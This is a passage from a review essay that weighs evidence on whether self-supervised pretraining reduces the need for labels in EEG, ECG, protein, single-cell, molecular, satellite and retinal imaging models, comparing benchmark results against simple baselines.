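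On the large TUAB dataset, the pretrained EEGPT scored 0.003 lower than the same network without pretraining. This looks as if pretraining helps less when labels are plentiful, a pattern that EEG-Arena did not find. But on TUEV, which is also large, pretraining raised EEGPT's score by 0.148. TUAB and TUEV test different tasks, so the difference may have nothing to do with the number of labels. EEG-Arena provides stronger evidence about the effect of label numbers because it varied them within each task.

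### A few trials from one person

Brain signals vary greatly between people, so a new user of a brain-computer interface often has to complete labelled practice trials. Pretraining would be useful if it shortened this step. Liu and colleagues tested 12 pretrained models on 13 datasets and compared them with specialist methods, including small neural networks trained from random weights.

In the few-label test, each model trained on a small part of one person's data and then classified the rest of that person's recordings. This used roughly 1/20 to 1/100 as much training data as the usual test, which trains on other people and leaves the target person out. For imagined movement, the models trained on fewer than 30 labelled trials per class; for emotions, on one film clip per class; and for seizures, on a single earlier seizure.

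Pretrained models did not consistently perform best. Liu and colleagues conclude that specialist models trained from scratch remain competitive on many tasks, and that larger pretrained models are not necessarily better. One pretrained model, CBraMod, came second on the emotion dataset SEED with one clip per class. Liu and colleagues also describe several pretrained models' results as encouraging on a dataset of responses to flickering lights, where there were only 12 training trials per class.

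These tests may favour small networks. When the training and test data come from the same person, usually wearing the same electrodes, a network does not have to learn how brains or headsets differ. Pretraining on thousands of people might be more useful when the model must work for someone who has provided no labels, though it would then need labelled recordings from other people.

### Why the heart and brain results might differ

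Heartbeats repeat, and the 12 leads record the same event from different angles, so one part of an ECG contains much information about the rest. Lewis and colleagues found that their model's average AUROC fell only from 0.936 to 0.927 when it used four leads instead of 12. An encoder that predicts hidden parts of an ECG therefore has to learn the shape and timing of the heartbeat, which doctors also use for diagnosis.

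In an EEG, the response of interest may be small compared with the background activity. Liu and colleagues warn that a model trained to reconstruct the raw signal may use its capacity to model noise. EEG electrode layouts also vary. The BCI IV 2b dataset has three EEG channels and SEED-IV has 62, while most hospital ECGs have the same 12 leads.

A shortage of pretraining data is unlikely to be the main reason. REVE learned from more than 61,000 hours of EEG, whereas ECG-JEPA learned from 174,000 ECG recordings, or about 480 hours if each lasted ten seconds.

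Differences in the tests explain part of the contrast. The ECG ratios describe three leading models on one dataset, while the EEG gains are averages over ten models and many tasks. The ECG baseline was S4, a strong network in its own right, whereas EEG-Arena used untrained copies of the pretrained models. Al-Masud and colleagues' curves allow a similar comparison for ECG-CPC, which led the same network trained from random weights by about 0.02 in AUROC at both 2,000 and 10,000 labels. Even with a similar baseline, the ECG gain did not grow with more labels as the EEG gains did.

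## Genomes, cells, proteins and molecules

In molecular biology and chemistry, obtaining a label usually requires a laboratory experiment. To find out whether a mutation makes an enzyme more active, for example, someone has to produce the mutated enzyme and test it. Unlabelled data is much easier to get. The developers of ProGen3, a family of protein models, drew on 3.4 billion full-length protein sequences, according to *Scaling Unlocks Broader Generation and Deeper Functional Understanding of Proteins*. *Single-Cell Whole-Transcriptome Detection Expands the Observable RNA Space for AI Virtual-Cell Models* reports that public databases also hold gene-activity profiles of tens or hundreds of millions of single cells.

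Deep mutational scanning measures thousands of mutants at once, but Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction* that it takes a lot of work and suits only effects that are easy to measure. Measuring the property an engineer cares about, such as crop yield, often requires a slow test that can cover only a few dozen variants.

### Better proteins from 24 measurements

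A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 common kinds. A model called UniRep learned to predict the next amino acid in more than 20 million natural sequences. In 2021 its developers used it to improve two proteins with very few measurements. One was green fluorescent protein (GFP), which makes a jellyfish glow, and the other was TEM-1 β-lactamase, an enzyme that protects bacteria from antibiotics. They worked in five steps:

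1. Continue the pretraining on almost 80,000 unlabelled sequences related to the target protein.
2. Make 24 or 96 mutants of the protein and measure how well each one works.
3. Freeze the encoder and fit a linear model that predicts the measurements from its features.
4. Search by computer for mutants with high predicted scores.
5. Make the most promising designs and measure them.

Two baselines used the same measurements. One had no pretraining and used one-hot encoding, which records the amino acid at each position as a list of nineteen 0s and a single 1. The other was UniRep's network, trained from random weights on only the related sequences.

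For GFP, about 10% of the designs based on UniRep glowed more brightly than the original protein, compared with about 2% for the network trained only on related sequences and close to zero for one-hot encoding. For the enzyme, UniRep's success rate was two to three times that of the network trained on related sequences and five to ten times that of one-hot encoding. The developers estimated that measuring 24 mutants and then 24 designs would yield about two improved GFPs on average. Several of their designs were about as bright as a version of GFP that had taken years to engineer.

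This is strong evidence for pretraining, because labels really were scarce and the developers tested the predictions by making new proteins, but it does not give a label-efficiency ratio.

A stronger baseline changes the picture. Researchers later compared 13 published methods on 19 sets of measured mutants, using between 48 and 240 training labels. They added a simple method of their own, a linear model with one extra feature:

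predicted fitness = w·x + c·s

Fitness here means any measured property, such as brightness or stability. The list x is the one-hot encoding, and s is the log-probability of the mutant under a model trained only on the protein's natural relatives. Training fits the weights w and c to the measurements. The method usually beat regression on UniRep's features when s came from a statistical model of pairs of positions. With s from a small neural network instead, it ranked first or tied for first on 15 of the 19 datasets.

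Unlabelled sequences therefore reduce the number of measurements needed, but a small model trained on one protein's relatives can provide much of that reduction. With 80% of each dataset used for training, plain one-hot regression was among the best methods, so the benefit of unlabelled sequences shrank as labels were added.

The same researchers found that even a trivial method can produce an impressive-looking correlation. On a large GFP dataset, counting the mutations gave a rank correlation of 0.45 with brightness, because most mutations are harmful. UniRep scored 0.60 without labels, and the small neural network scored 0.67.

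### Larger protein models and mutation effects

A protein model can also rank mutations without any measurements. The usual score compares the probability of the new amino acid with that of the original one:

score = log p(mutant) − log p(original)

If the model gives the original amino acid a probability of 0.6 and the mutant 0.03, the score is log(0.03/0.6), or about −3.0, which suggests a harmful mutation. A score near 0 suggests a harmless one.

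Larger models predict hidden amino acids better, but beyond a certain size they get worse at ranking mutations. Hou and colleagues examined 154 mutation experiments from ProteinGym, a public benchmark. In the ESM2 family, the model with 650 million parameters beat those with 3 billion and 15 billion. Similarly, xTrimoPGLM's 3-billion-parameter version beat those with 10 billion and 100 billion, and ProGen3's smaller versions beat those with 10 billion and 46 billion.

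Hou and colleagues trace the decline to overconfidence. If a model gives the original amino acid a probability of 0.999 at every position, only 0.001 is left for all the alternatives and nearly every mutation looks very harmful, while equal probabilities for all 20 amino acids would make every mutation look harmless. Performance peaked when the typical probability of the original amino acid was about 0.3, and at that level ESM2 models of all sizes did about equally well. For PTEN, a protein that helps prevent cancer, the model with 150 million parameters had a rank correlation of 0.55 with measured cell growth. The smallest and largest models, with 8 million and 15 billion parameters, both scored below 0.3.

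The decline is in predictions made without labels. Hou and colleagues note that larger models tend to do better after fine-tuning on measured fitness, which supports the case ProGen3's developers make for scale. More pretraining data can help too. *Scaling and Saturation Protein Language Models with Biological Data* compared models trained on yearly snapshots of a protein database from 2011 to 2024. Their performance at predicting protein function did not improve every year, but it had not levelled off by the last snapshot.

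### Single-cell models without labels

Geneformer and scGPT are widely used models that learn from single-cell RNA counts, which show how active each gene is in a cell. Geneformer, pretrained on 27.4 million cells, receives a list of a cell's genes ranked by activity and predicts the missing genes. The largest version of scGPT, pretrained on 33 million cells, divides each gene's activity into 50 levels and predicts the hidden levels. It also learns a single set of features for the whole cell.

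Biologists often use such data to look for cell types that nobody has described yet, so there are no labels for fine-tuning. Kedzierska, Crawford and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-shot evaluation reveals limitations of single-cell foundation models*, therefore tested both models with frozen weights and no labels. On five datasets, they measured how well the features grouped cells of the same known type, and compared the models with three baselines. The simplest baseline kept only the 2,000 genes whose activity varied most between cells. The other two, Harmony and scVI, were established methods fitted to each dataset without labels.

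Overall, both pretrained models grouped cell types less well than all three baselines, although scGPT did best on one dataset of blood cells. Two of the five datasets had been part of scGPT's pretraining data, but this did not give it a consistent advantage. The models also had trouble separating biological differences from differences between experiments. In Geneformer's features, the experiment a cell came from explained more of the variation than it did in the original data.

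Pretraining helped scGPT, as the pretrained versions had higher median scores than the same network with random weights. But the version pretrained on 33 million cells from many tissues did slightly worse than one pretrained on 10.3 million blood and bone marrow cells, even on some other tissues.

Kedzierska and colleagues then tested whether the models had learned the task they were trained on. When scGPT predicted hidden gene activity levels directly from the visible genes, its error was larger than if it had always predicted the average. When it used the cell's overall features, it did only slightly better than predicting the average. The poor features may therefore result from the model's failure to learn its training task well, which training on more cells would not necessarily fix.

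*A unified framework enables accessible deployment and comprehensive benchmarking* also found that, without labels, single-cell models rarely beat classical methods, but with just one labelled cell per type, many of them beat raw gene activity. This is direct evidence for the claim about scarce labels, though raw activity is an easy baseline. Comparing the models with a classical method that compresses the 2,000 most variable genes would show more clearly what large-scale pretraining adds, because that method also learns from unlabelled cells.

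### Predicting the effect of switching genes on or off

Drug researchers want to know how a cell will respond when they switch genes on or off, but testing every pair of genes would take too many experiments. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tests how well five single-cell foundation models and two other deep-learning models predict these responses, compared with very simple baselines.

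Their first test used measurements of cancer cells in which other researchers had boosted the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs. The models trained on all the single genes and 62 of the pairs, then predicted the other 62 pairs. The additive baseline simply adds the two separate effects:

ŷ = y_A + y_B − y_0

Here y_0 is a gene's normal activity, and y_A and y_B are its activity after boosting gene A or gene B, all on a logarithmic scale. If the normal level is 5.0, and boosting A raises it to 6.0 and boosting B raises it to 5.5, the predicted level after boosting both is 6.0 + 5.5 − 5.0 = 6.5. This baseline uses no data on pairs during training, yet all seven deep-learning models had substantially larger errors.

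Adding the effects of single genes cannot reveal interactions, where the combined effect of two genes differs from the sum of their separate effects. Detecting interactions is a major reason to want a more complex model. The data contained 5,035 interactions out of 124,000 possible ones, and none of the models detected them better than a baseline that always predicts no change from the normal state.

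A second test asked about single genes that were absent from the training experiments. The baseline was a linear model that gives each measured gene a list of ten numbers, g, and each switched gene another ten, p:

ŷ = g·Wp + b

W is a table of 100 weights, and b is the measured gene's average activity over the training experiments. No deep-learning model consistently beat this baseline, or even b alone.

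Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also replaced g in the linear model with the pretrained models' gene features. The linear model then predicted better than the simple average, but not consistently better than it did with its own features. The most accurate method took p from gene-switching experiments on a different type of cell. Pretraining therefore helped, but the benefit was clear only when the pretraining data came from the same kind of experiment.

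The team took some care to be fair to the pretrained models. They asked the models' developers to check the code, and when one group's correction made its model perform worse, the team reported the original result. However, all four datasets came from laboratory-grown cell lines, which the team describes as cancer lines, and Geneformer's developers had excluded cancer cells from pretraining because those cells carry so many mutations.

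Other tests reached similar conclusions. *Systema* found that simple averages did about as well as scGPT and two other models on data from ten experiments. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025) reports that a simple baseline beat the leading deep-learning methods. But the review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* cites newer benchmarks that include measures on which foundation models do better, and concludes that "the jury is still out".

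### Models for exploration

Developers of single-cell models see uses for them beyond achieving high prediction scores. Interviewed in *Current opinions on large cellular models*, scBERT's developers list finding new cell types and marker genes among its uses. Geneformer's developer says the model pointed to a previously unknown regulator in heart muscle cells without any fine-tuning. With limited patient data, it also suggested treatment targets for a heart muscle disease. Laboratory experiments confirmed both findings.

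A model that helps researchers choose good experiments could be valuable even if its average predictions are poor. But a few confirmed discoveries do not show how many a simpler method would have made from the same data. Kedzierska and colleagues also argue that performance without labels matters more in exploratory work, because a researcher looking for unknown cell types has no labels to fine-tune on.

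One exploratory use is to infer links between genes from a model's attention weights, which control how much each gene influences the features of another. *Systematic evaluation of single-cell foundation model interpretability* tested such links in scGPT and Geneformer. Adding the links to simple features of individual genes did not improve predictions of which genes respond to an intervention.

### DNA models and AlphaGenome

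In DNA tests by Xu and colleagues, a tuned supervised network outperformed pretrained models overall, though not on every type of task. Evo 2, released in 2025, is a much larger model trained to predict the next letter in genomes from across the tree of life. It can also score protein mutations, because genes encode proteins. On ProteinGym, Evo 2 and its predecessor Evo ranked near the bottom, below many models trained directly on proteins. This shows that a large DNA model is a poor substitute for a protein model, but it doesn't show how well such a model would do on DNA tasks with few labels.

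AlphaGenome, described in *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026), instead learns from measurements. It takes a million letters of DNA as input and predicts thousands of kinds of laboratory data along the sequence, including how active genes are, which stretches of DNA are accessible and where the cell cuts and joins its RNA. It was trained on data from humans and mice.

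AlphaGenome uses supervised learning, but its labels are unusually plentiful. A single sequencing experiment can produce values along a whole genome, whereas testing one mutated enzyme produces one value. The commentary *AlphaGenome* explains that users judge a mutation by running the model on the DNA with and without it and comparing the predictions. The model can assess a mutation that nobody has labelled as harmful or harmless because it learned from measurements of the processes that such mutations disrupt. Effects specific to one tissue remain difficult to predict.

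AlphaGenome offers an alternative to self-supervision where one kind of label is scarce and a related kind is abundant. Its developers had far more measurements than most laboratories could collect, so it does not show that self-supervision fails on DNA.

### Small molecules and chemical fingerprints

Chemists have long described molecules with fingerprints, lists of numbers that a fixed formula calculates from the structure. The usual one, ECFP, needs no training. It assigns a number to the pattern of neighbouring atoms around each atom and counts how often each pattern occurs. A linear model or a set of decision trees can then learn from the counts to predict, for example, whether a molecule is toxic.

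In *Benchmarking Pretrained Molecular Embedding Models for Molecular Representation Learning*, Praski, Adamczyk and Czech (2025) compared 24 pretrained neural networks and four molecular fingerprints on 25 datasets. They froze the networks and trained the same simple classifiers on every set of features. The test molecules had different core structures from the training molecules. The table gives the average AUROC for the ECFP fingerprint and seven of the networks, and the result of a statistical comparison that treats small differences as ties.

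| Features | Pretraining task | AUROC | Compared with ECFP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheMeleon | calculated properties | **0.812** | better |
| R-MAT | hidden parts, then calculated properties | 0.809 | equivalent |
| MolBERT | hidden parts and calculated properties | 0.805 | equivalent |
| ChemBERTa | calculated properties | 0.800 | equivalent |
| ECFP | none | 0.800 | – |
| MoLFormer | hidden parts | 0.798 | equivalent |
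| ChemGPT | next symbol | 0.739 | worse |
| SimSon | matching two versions of a molecule | 0.735 | worse |

Of the networks compared with ECFP, only CheMeleon did better, while seven were equivalent and 16 were worse. On 11 further datasets, CheMeleon averaged 0.821 and ECFP 0.810, but a stricter analysis was inconclusive about whether the difference was large enough to matter. ECFP also processes 10,000 molecules in less than a second, compared with ten seconds for CheMeleon and about four minutes for R-MAT.

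The four networks with a better average rank than ECFP all learned to predict properties that software can calculate from a molecule's structure. This training needs no laboratory labels, but it relies on chemists' knowledge of which properties matter. In ChemBERTa, the version trained this way beat the version trained to predict hidden symbols at every model size. CheMeleon's training targets, a set of calculated properties called Mordred, scored 0.802 when the classifiers used them directly, so pretraining added about 0.01.

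ChemGPT's developers had shown that its training loss falls predictably as the model grows, up to 1.2 billion parameters. Yet ChemGPT's features ranked 24th of the 28 sets, so a lower loss on predicting chemical symbols did not guarantee useful features.

Praski and colleagues did not fine-tune the networks, partly because fine-tuning can easily overfit on small datasets, and they did not vary the number of labels. Fine-tuned networks might do better. In the PCBA experiments described earlier, pretrained networks started ahead of networks trained from scratch when labels were few. The two findings are compatible, because a network can benefit from pretraining and still perform no better than a fingerprint.

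### Why proteins come out better

The usual explanation is that evolution has already filtered protein sequences. A mutation that breaks an essential protein tends to disappear, because the organisms that carry it leave fewer offspring. The sequences in a database therefore mostly encode functional proteins, and an amino acid that stays the same across many species is probably important. In effect, each natural sequence is weakly labelled as functional without anyone having to measure it.

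Other biological and chemical data lacks such a convenient filter. A chemical database lists compounds that people have made or could make, but a compound's presence there is little evidence of whether it is toxic. A cell profile shows which genes are active together, but not what would happen if one were switched off.

If the explanation is right, protein models should predict mutation effects best when their probabilities match the patterns evolution has left. Hou and colleagues found this for the ESM models. At each position in a protein, they compared the model's probability for the original amino acid with how well evolution had preserved it in related proteins. The model ranked mutations better when the two matched more closely.

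Models trained only on a protein's relatives also identified sensitive positions more reliably than large general models. For each model, Hou and colleagues selected the tenth of positions where it gave the original amino acid the highest probability. At the positions selected using EVE, which learns from one protein family at a time, an average of 12.8 of the 19 possible mutations per position were harmful, compared with 9.0 for the largest ESM2 model. This supports the idea that the useful information comes from evolution and that a large general model captures it imperfectly.

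The GFP experiment suggests how the filter reduces the number of measurements needed. Evolution did not select GFP for the brightness engineers want, so natural sequences alone cannot identify the best design. But they can help rule out mutants that are likely to be broken, so engineers can use the 24 measurements to find which of the remaining changes increase brightness. The network trained only on GFP's relatives did much worse than full UniRep, so general knowledge of proteins also mattered.

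The filter is also imperfect because databases sample evolution unevenly. *Protein Language Models* questions whether these databases represent the range of working proteins accurately enough for larger models to keep improving. Valence Labs' *Protein language models are biased by unequal sequence sampling* summarises a study in which the species a protein came from explained 26% to 69% of the variation in model probabilities, after accounting for the type of protein. A high probability may therefore partly reflect how many similar species researchers have sequenced.

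Evo 2's results are harder to explain this way. The genes in its training data went through the same evolutionary filter as the proteins they encode, yet it ranks mutations poorly. Evolutionary filtering may be necessary for this kind of success, but it is not sufficient. A DNA model also has to learn how genes encode proteins, and much of its training data has little to do with protein function.

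Differences in the tests may explain part of the contrast between fields. Protein benchmarks mostly cover small changes to a known protein, and the protein's relatives are an excellent guide to the effects of such changes. The single-cell tests covered interventions that were absent from the pretraining data. UniRep's developers also compared it with weaker baselines than those used for the single-cell models. Its advantage largely disappeared once researchers gave a linear model a score derived from the protein's relatives.

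## Pretraining on the field's own data or on general images

The argument for pretraining in specialised fields relies on their large archives of unlabelled data. If those archives are the source of the improvement, an encoder pretrained on satellite images should do better on satellite tasks than one pretrained by the same method on everyday photographs. Most comparisons can't test this because the models also differ in training task, size or tuning. In the Mississippi study, for example, extra pretraining on local images raised the scores of ImageNet networks by 1.7 points, but the training task changed along with the images.

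### Five matched pairs of satellite models

*Satellite Pretraining Is Not One Thing* (Agrawal, Sathish and Nambiar, 2026) pairs each of five satellite encoders with a general encoder that has the same architecture and training task. It pairs SatDINO with DINO, RemoteCLIP with CLIP, and both SatMAE and Scale-MAE with MAE. The fifth pair is two versions of DINOv3, a later self-distillation model, one trained on 1.7 billion web images and the other, DINOv3-SAT, on 493 million satellite images.

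The task was to name what an aerial or satellite image shows, such as a tennis court or a forest. Agrawal and colleagues froze the encoders, trained linear probes on 10% of each dataset and tested them on the other 90%, using six random splits. The table gives each satellite encoder's accuracy minus its partner's, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Labelled images | SatDINO | Scale-MAE | RemoteCLIP | SatMAE | DINOv3-SAT |
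|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternNet | 3,040 | +0.3 | +0.1 | +0.4 | −2.0 | −1.9 |
| RSICD | 873 | +1.9 | +4.7 | excluded | −2.6 | −13.3 |
| EuroSAT | 1,620 | +0.1 | +0.8 | +1.5 | −1.2 | −1.6 |
| UC Merced | 210 | +0.8 | −2.2 | excluded | −8.8 | −22.5 |
| RESISC45 | 3,150 | +1.7 | +1.9 | +1.7 | −6.5 | −12.4 |

Satellite pretraining helped three encoders and harmed two, and the losses were much larger than the gains. RemoteCLIP's improvement is weak evidence that unlabelled data helps, because the model started from CLIP's weights and then trained on captioned satellite images. Its training data also included the images from two test sets, so the comparison excludes those sets. Of the four encoders trained on images alone, two improved and two got worse.

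The differences grew as labels became scarcer. With 1% of the labels, SatDINO led DINO by 8.9 points on RSICD and Scale-MAE led MAE by 15.4. With 50%, the leads were 0.4 and 2.5. DINOv3-SAT trailed its partner on UC Merced by 46.1 points with one labelled image per class and by 8.0 with half of the labels. The choice of encoder therefore matters most to users with few labels.

Small man-made objects accounted for much of the difference. On RESISC45, DINOv3-SAT lost more than 30 points on basketball courts, tennis courts and palaces, while RemoteCLIP gained 13 on tennis courts. Scores on forests, deserts, lakes and other natural scenes changed much less.

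Since the type of pretraining data is such a poor guide, Agrawal and colleagues recommend testing candidates on a small labelled sample. One cheap test is the silhouette score, which for each image is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the average distance between the image's features and those of other images in its class, and b is the average distance to the nearest other class. A score near 1 means the classes are well separated, and a score near 0 means they overlap. On RESISC45, the web version of DINOv3 averaged 0.17 and DINOv3-SAT 0.03. On four of the five datasets, the score ranked the 14 encoders in the study almost exactly as a nearest-neighbour classifier did, even when the sample had only 210 images. This agreement is partly expected because both methods use the same distances. The ranking could also change after fine-tuning.

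### Why the same images gave opposite results

SatMAE and Scale-MAE are masked autoencoders of the same size that learned from the same satellite images. Scale-MAE scored higher than MAE on four of the five datasets, but SatMAE scored lower than MAE on all five. This difference must come from how the two models learned from the images.

They differ most visibly in how they handle scale. A tennis court is about 24 metres long, so it spans 40 pixels in an image with 0.6-metre pixels but two or three in an image with 10-metre pixels. An ordinary position code gives the encoder each patch's place in the image. Scale-MAE's code also depends on how much ground a pixel covers, and its decoder reconstructs coarse shapes and fine detail at separate scales. This could help the encoder recognise the same object at different sizes, which would fit the results for small objects.

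The study does not prove this explanation, because there is only one public version of each model and other details of their training differ too. Agrawal and colleagues also had no reliable pixel sizes for the test images and gave Scale-MAE a fixed value of one metre. The model therefore had no correct scale information during the test, so its advantage must come from what it learned in pretraining. They ruled out one simpler cause, a mismatch in how SatMAE's input was normalised, because changing the normalisation moved its scores by about a point at most.

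A more controlled experiment also suggests that scale matters. In *Do Satellite Tasks Need Special Pretraining?*, Vanyan, Barseghyan and colleagues (2025) trained iBOT, a self-distillation model, on about two million satellite image tiles, once with random resizing as an augmentation and once without. They compared both versions with the original iBOT, which was trained on ImageNet photographs. In linear probes on RESISC45, the ImageNet version scored 91.7%. The satellite version scored slightly lower without resizing, at 91.0%, but higher with it, at 94.6%.

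The advantage did not hold under other conditions. After fine-tuning, all three versions were within 1.2 points of each other. When the test images were reduced to an eighth of their original resolution, a linear probe on the ImageNet version scored 40.2%, compared with 25.1% for the better satellite version. Vanyan and colleagues conclude that satellite pretraining does not consistently improve results at this model size.

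Other changes to the training task can also matter. *NeighborMAE* (2026) adapts masked reconstruction to use the links between neighbouring satellite images. Pretrained on the same images as SatMAE and Scale-MAE, it raised linear-probe accuracy by 2.0 points over a plain masked autoencoder and, after fine-tuning, raised mIoU on two mapping tasks by 2.7 and 2.2 points.

The features used by the probe partly explain DINOv3-SAT's poor results. The main comparison used a single set of features that summarises the whole image. When Agrawal and colleagues averaged the features of the separate patches instead, the model's accuracy on UC Merced rose from 72.7% to 84.9%, still below the web version's 95.2%. DINOv3's own developers report that the satellite version is better at estimating the height of forest canopies. This task needs a value for every location, so a model that is bad at naming scenes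 may still be useful for mapping.

### Exchanging only the images

In the matched pairs, the amount of data and some training details varied along with the type of image. Lahrichi, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Is Self-Supervised Pre-training on Satellite Imagery Better than ImageNet?*, removed most of these differences by doing all the pretraining themselves. They collected GeoNet, about a million satellite images chosen to cover cities, farmland, disaster areas and other landscapes around the world. They then used MAE and SwAV to train the same networks on either GeoNet or ImageNet, with the same image size and number of passes through the data. SwAV learns by predicting the cluster that another view of the same image belongs to.

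The encoders were tested on six satellite tasks with 64, 256 and 1,024 labelled images. Across 36 comparisons after fine-tuning, the average difference in score between GeoNet and ImageNet pretraining was less than 0.001 (on a scale from 0 to 1). With linear probes, GeoNet was ahead by about 0.005 on average. Its clearest advantage was on the land-cover dataset SEN12MS, where SwAV with 1,024 labels scored 0.59 with GeoNet and 0.49 with ImageNet.

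Self-supervision helped more than the choice of images. With 64 labels and fine-tuning, SwAV averaged 0.50 over the six tasks whether it was pretrained on GeoNet's satellite images or on everyday photographs, while a network pretrained on ImageNet's labels averaged 0.45. Researchers who compared only the GeoNet encoder with this supervised network would have wrongly attributed the gain to satellite images.

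Pretraining on another satellite dataset, SSL4EO, gave almost the same results as GeoNet, which suggests that GeoNet was not simply a poor collection. Training on ImageNet first and GeoNet second improved results on five of the six tasks, usually by only one or two points. Continuing from ImageNet weights also worked best in the Mississippi study.

Lahrichi and colleagues then measured how well the two masked autoencoders reconstructed images from the six tasks. The ImageNet model had the lower error on three tasks. On African land cover, its error was 0.076, compared with 0.098 for the GeoNet model. Pretraining on one collection of satellite images may therefore prepare a model less well for another collection than one might expect, given that both are satellite images.

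This experiment has two important limits. ImageNet's photographs are larger, so the ImageNet models could draw on about four times as many distinct pixels. The satellite images included only red, green and blue, three of the 13 bands the satellite records. Everyday photographs contain no infrared or radar data, so the field's own data may matter more for models that use them. TerraMind, which learns from several kinds of satellite data, beat a fine-tuned ImageNet model by almost five points on French crops.

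### RETFound against smaller and more general models

Eye clinics can use RETFound or one of many general models, and the smaller general models are cheaper to run. In *Compact vision models match domain-specific foundation models*, Isztl, Spitznagel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned nine models for four diagnostic tasks. RETFound has 303 million parameters, while SwinV2-tiny, the strongest of the small models, has 27.6 million and started from ImageNet weights.

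*When Do Domain-Specific Foundation Models Justify Their Cost?* (2025), an earlier version of the study, reports that SwinV2-tiny was 97.93% accurate and RETFound 97.29% on OCT scans with eight possible diagnoses. For grading macular oedema, the scores were 99.24% and 99.06%, a difference of about one image. SwinV2-tiny scored 93.19% on glaucoma, which the 2026 paper describes as the best result, although one of its ranking tables puts RETFound first. On the hardest task, grading diabetic retinopathy in five steps, RETFound scored 71.15% and SwinV2-tiny 69.61%.

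Isztl and colleagues suggest that retinal pretraining helps distinguish similar grades when the severe ones are rare. Their F1 scores do not support this. Their version of F1 gives every grade equal weight, so it should show an advantage on rare grades, but SwinV2-tiny scored 0.702 and RETFound 0.700.

The study provides little evidence about scarce labels because its smallest training set had about 1,600 images, and the one for diabetic retinopathy had about 115,000. The researchers trained each model with one random seed, so they could not measure how much results varied between runs. They reported each model's best validation accuracy during 100 passes through the data, not its accuracy on a separate test set, and they did not test on images from an outside source. Small general models are clearly good enough for some well-labelled tasks, but the study does not show whether they would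 be good enough for a clinic with 100 images.

Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Is an Ultra Large Natural Image-Based Foundation Model Superior*, compared RETFound with three sizes of DINOv2. DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, was trained on 142 million everyday images. Which model did better depended on the disease. The largest DINOv2 was better at detecting diabetic retinopathy on all three datasets. On MESSIDOR-2, its AUROC was 0.906, against 0.883 for RETFound. RETFound was better at predicting heart failure, heart attack and stroke from a photograph of the eye.

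RETFound kept this second advantage in UK Biobank. For heart failure it scored 0.674, while the DINOv2 models scored 0.615 to 0.623. That lead of at least 0.051 was twice its 0.025 lead on patients from Moorfields, the hospital that supplied most of its pretraining images, so the advantage doesn't come only from training on images from Moorfields' cameras. But DINOv2 did better on external tests for diabetic retinopathy. After both models were fine-tuned on an Indian dataset, DINOv2 scored 0.817 on French images and RETFound scored 0.725.

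The same pattern held with 10% of the training data, and it fits Yew and colleagues' finding that RETFound helped more with diseases elsewhere in the body than with eye diseases. Glaucoma and retinopathy cause visible changes that a general encoder may already represent, while signs of heart disease are probably subtler. But we can't tell from this comparison whether pretraining on retinal images caused the difference, because RETFound was trained by reconstruction and DINOv2 by self-distillation.

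RETFound's developers have since made RETFound-DINOv2, which continues training from DINOv2's weights. Zhou, Nderitu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist versus Specialist Vision Foundation Models for Ocular Disease and Oculomics*, report that it averaged an AUROC of 0.830 over ten tasks after fine-tuning, compared with 0.731 for the DINOv2 model it started from. This suggests a large benefit from training on 904,000 retinal images.

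That baseline is probably too low. A much smaller DINOv2 scored 0.746 and the largest 0.800. In the DINOv3 family, one small model scored 0.801 and a slightly larger one 0.670. All the models had the same learning-rate schedule, and the erratic scores suggest it suited some of them badly. The best general model, DINOv3-large, averaged 0.816, so retinal pretraining beat it by 0.014.

With 10% of the training data, DINOv3-large scored slightly higher than the retinal model, at 0.728 against 0.720. This contradicts, at least on average, the paper's claim that the retinal model is more data-efficient. The retinal model had a larger advantage in predicting diseases such as stroke in UK Biobank, where it averaged 0.599 against 0.549 for DINOv3-large. Both scores are low, but the retinal model's lead agrees with the results of Hou and colleagues.

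### When a field has little unlabelled data

Few hospitals have a million images, so it matters how many a useful model needs. In *Training a high-performance retinal foundation model with half-the-data*, Engelmann and Bernabeu (2025) trained RETFound-Green on 75,000 public retinal photographs. The "half" in the title is relative to DERETFound, which used about 150,000. The original RETFound used 904,170 photographs, 12 times as many as RETFound-Green. It also needed 400 times as much computing, at an estimated cost of more than $10,000 compared with less than $100.

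All three models started from weights pretrained on everyday images (DINOv2's in the case of RETFound-Green), so training only had to adapt them to retinal images. Engelmann and Bernabeu attribute RETFound-Green's efficiency to its new training task, reconstructing abstract features of the image instead of pixels. They argue that reconstructing pixels may be a poor way to learn small structures, such as the deposits that can be the only difference between a diseased retina and a healthy one. They also used a smaller network, which let them process images at a higher resolution.

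In linear probes on a range of diseases, RETFound-Green had 36 statistically significant wins, compared with 11 for DERETFound and seven for RETFound. These counts make the result look more certain than it is, because the significance test treated 100 random resamplings of the same test images as separate evidence, so even tiny differences could count as wins. The experiment still casts doubt on whether RETFound needed all its images. It does not show how much the 75,000 photographs contributed, because the main comparisons did not include DINOv2 without retinal training.

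DERETFound's developers addressed the shortage by training an image generator, producing more than a million artificial retinal photographs, and pretraining on those before the real ones. This reduced the number of real photographs needed but took about 45% more computing than RETFound. A generator learns from real images, so it can't produce images of a disease or from a type of camera that those images lack.

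A third option is to pretrain on images from an unrelated field. In *Beyond Natural-Image Foundation Models*, Budimir, Gong and colleagues (2026) noticed that rivers and roads seen from space resemble the branching vessels of the retina. They froze the two versions of DINOv3 and trained a linear layer to outline structures in several kinds of eye image. The table gives Dice scores in percent.

| Task | DINOv3, web images | DINOv3-SAT |
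|---|---|---|
| Diabetic lesions and optic disc, standard photographs | 45.7 | **48.0** |
| Blood vessels, standard photographs | **60.6** | 60.5 |
| Bleeding, wide-angle photographs | 37.3 | **42.5** |
| Blood vessels, wide-angle photographs | 46.4 | **47.9** |

The original RETFound scored 43.2 on the first task and 57.0 on the second, below both general models, and a RETFound based on DINOv3 scored lower still. The resolution may have put the original at a disadvantage, because it was trained on images of 224 by 224 pixels and was given images of 1,024 by 1,024 here. One of the wide-angle datasets has only 15 images, so a small lead on it is weak evidence that one model is better.

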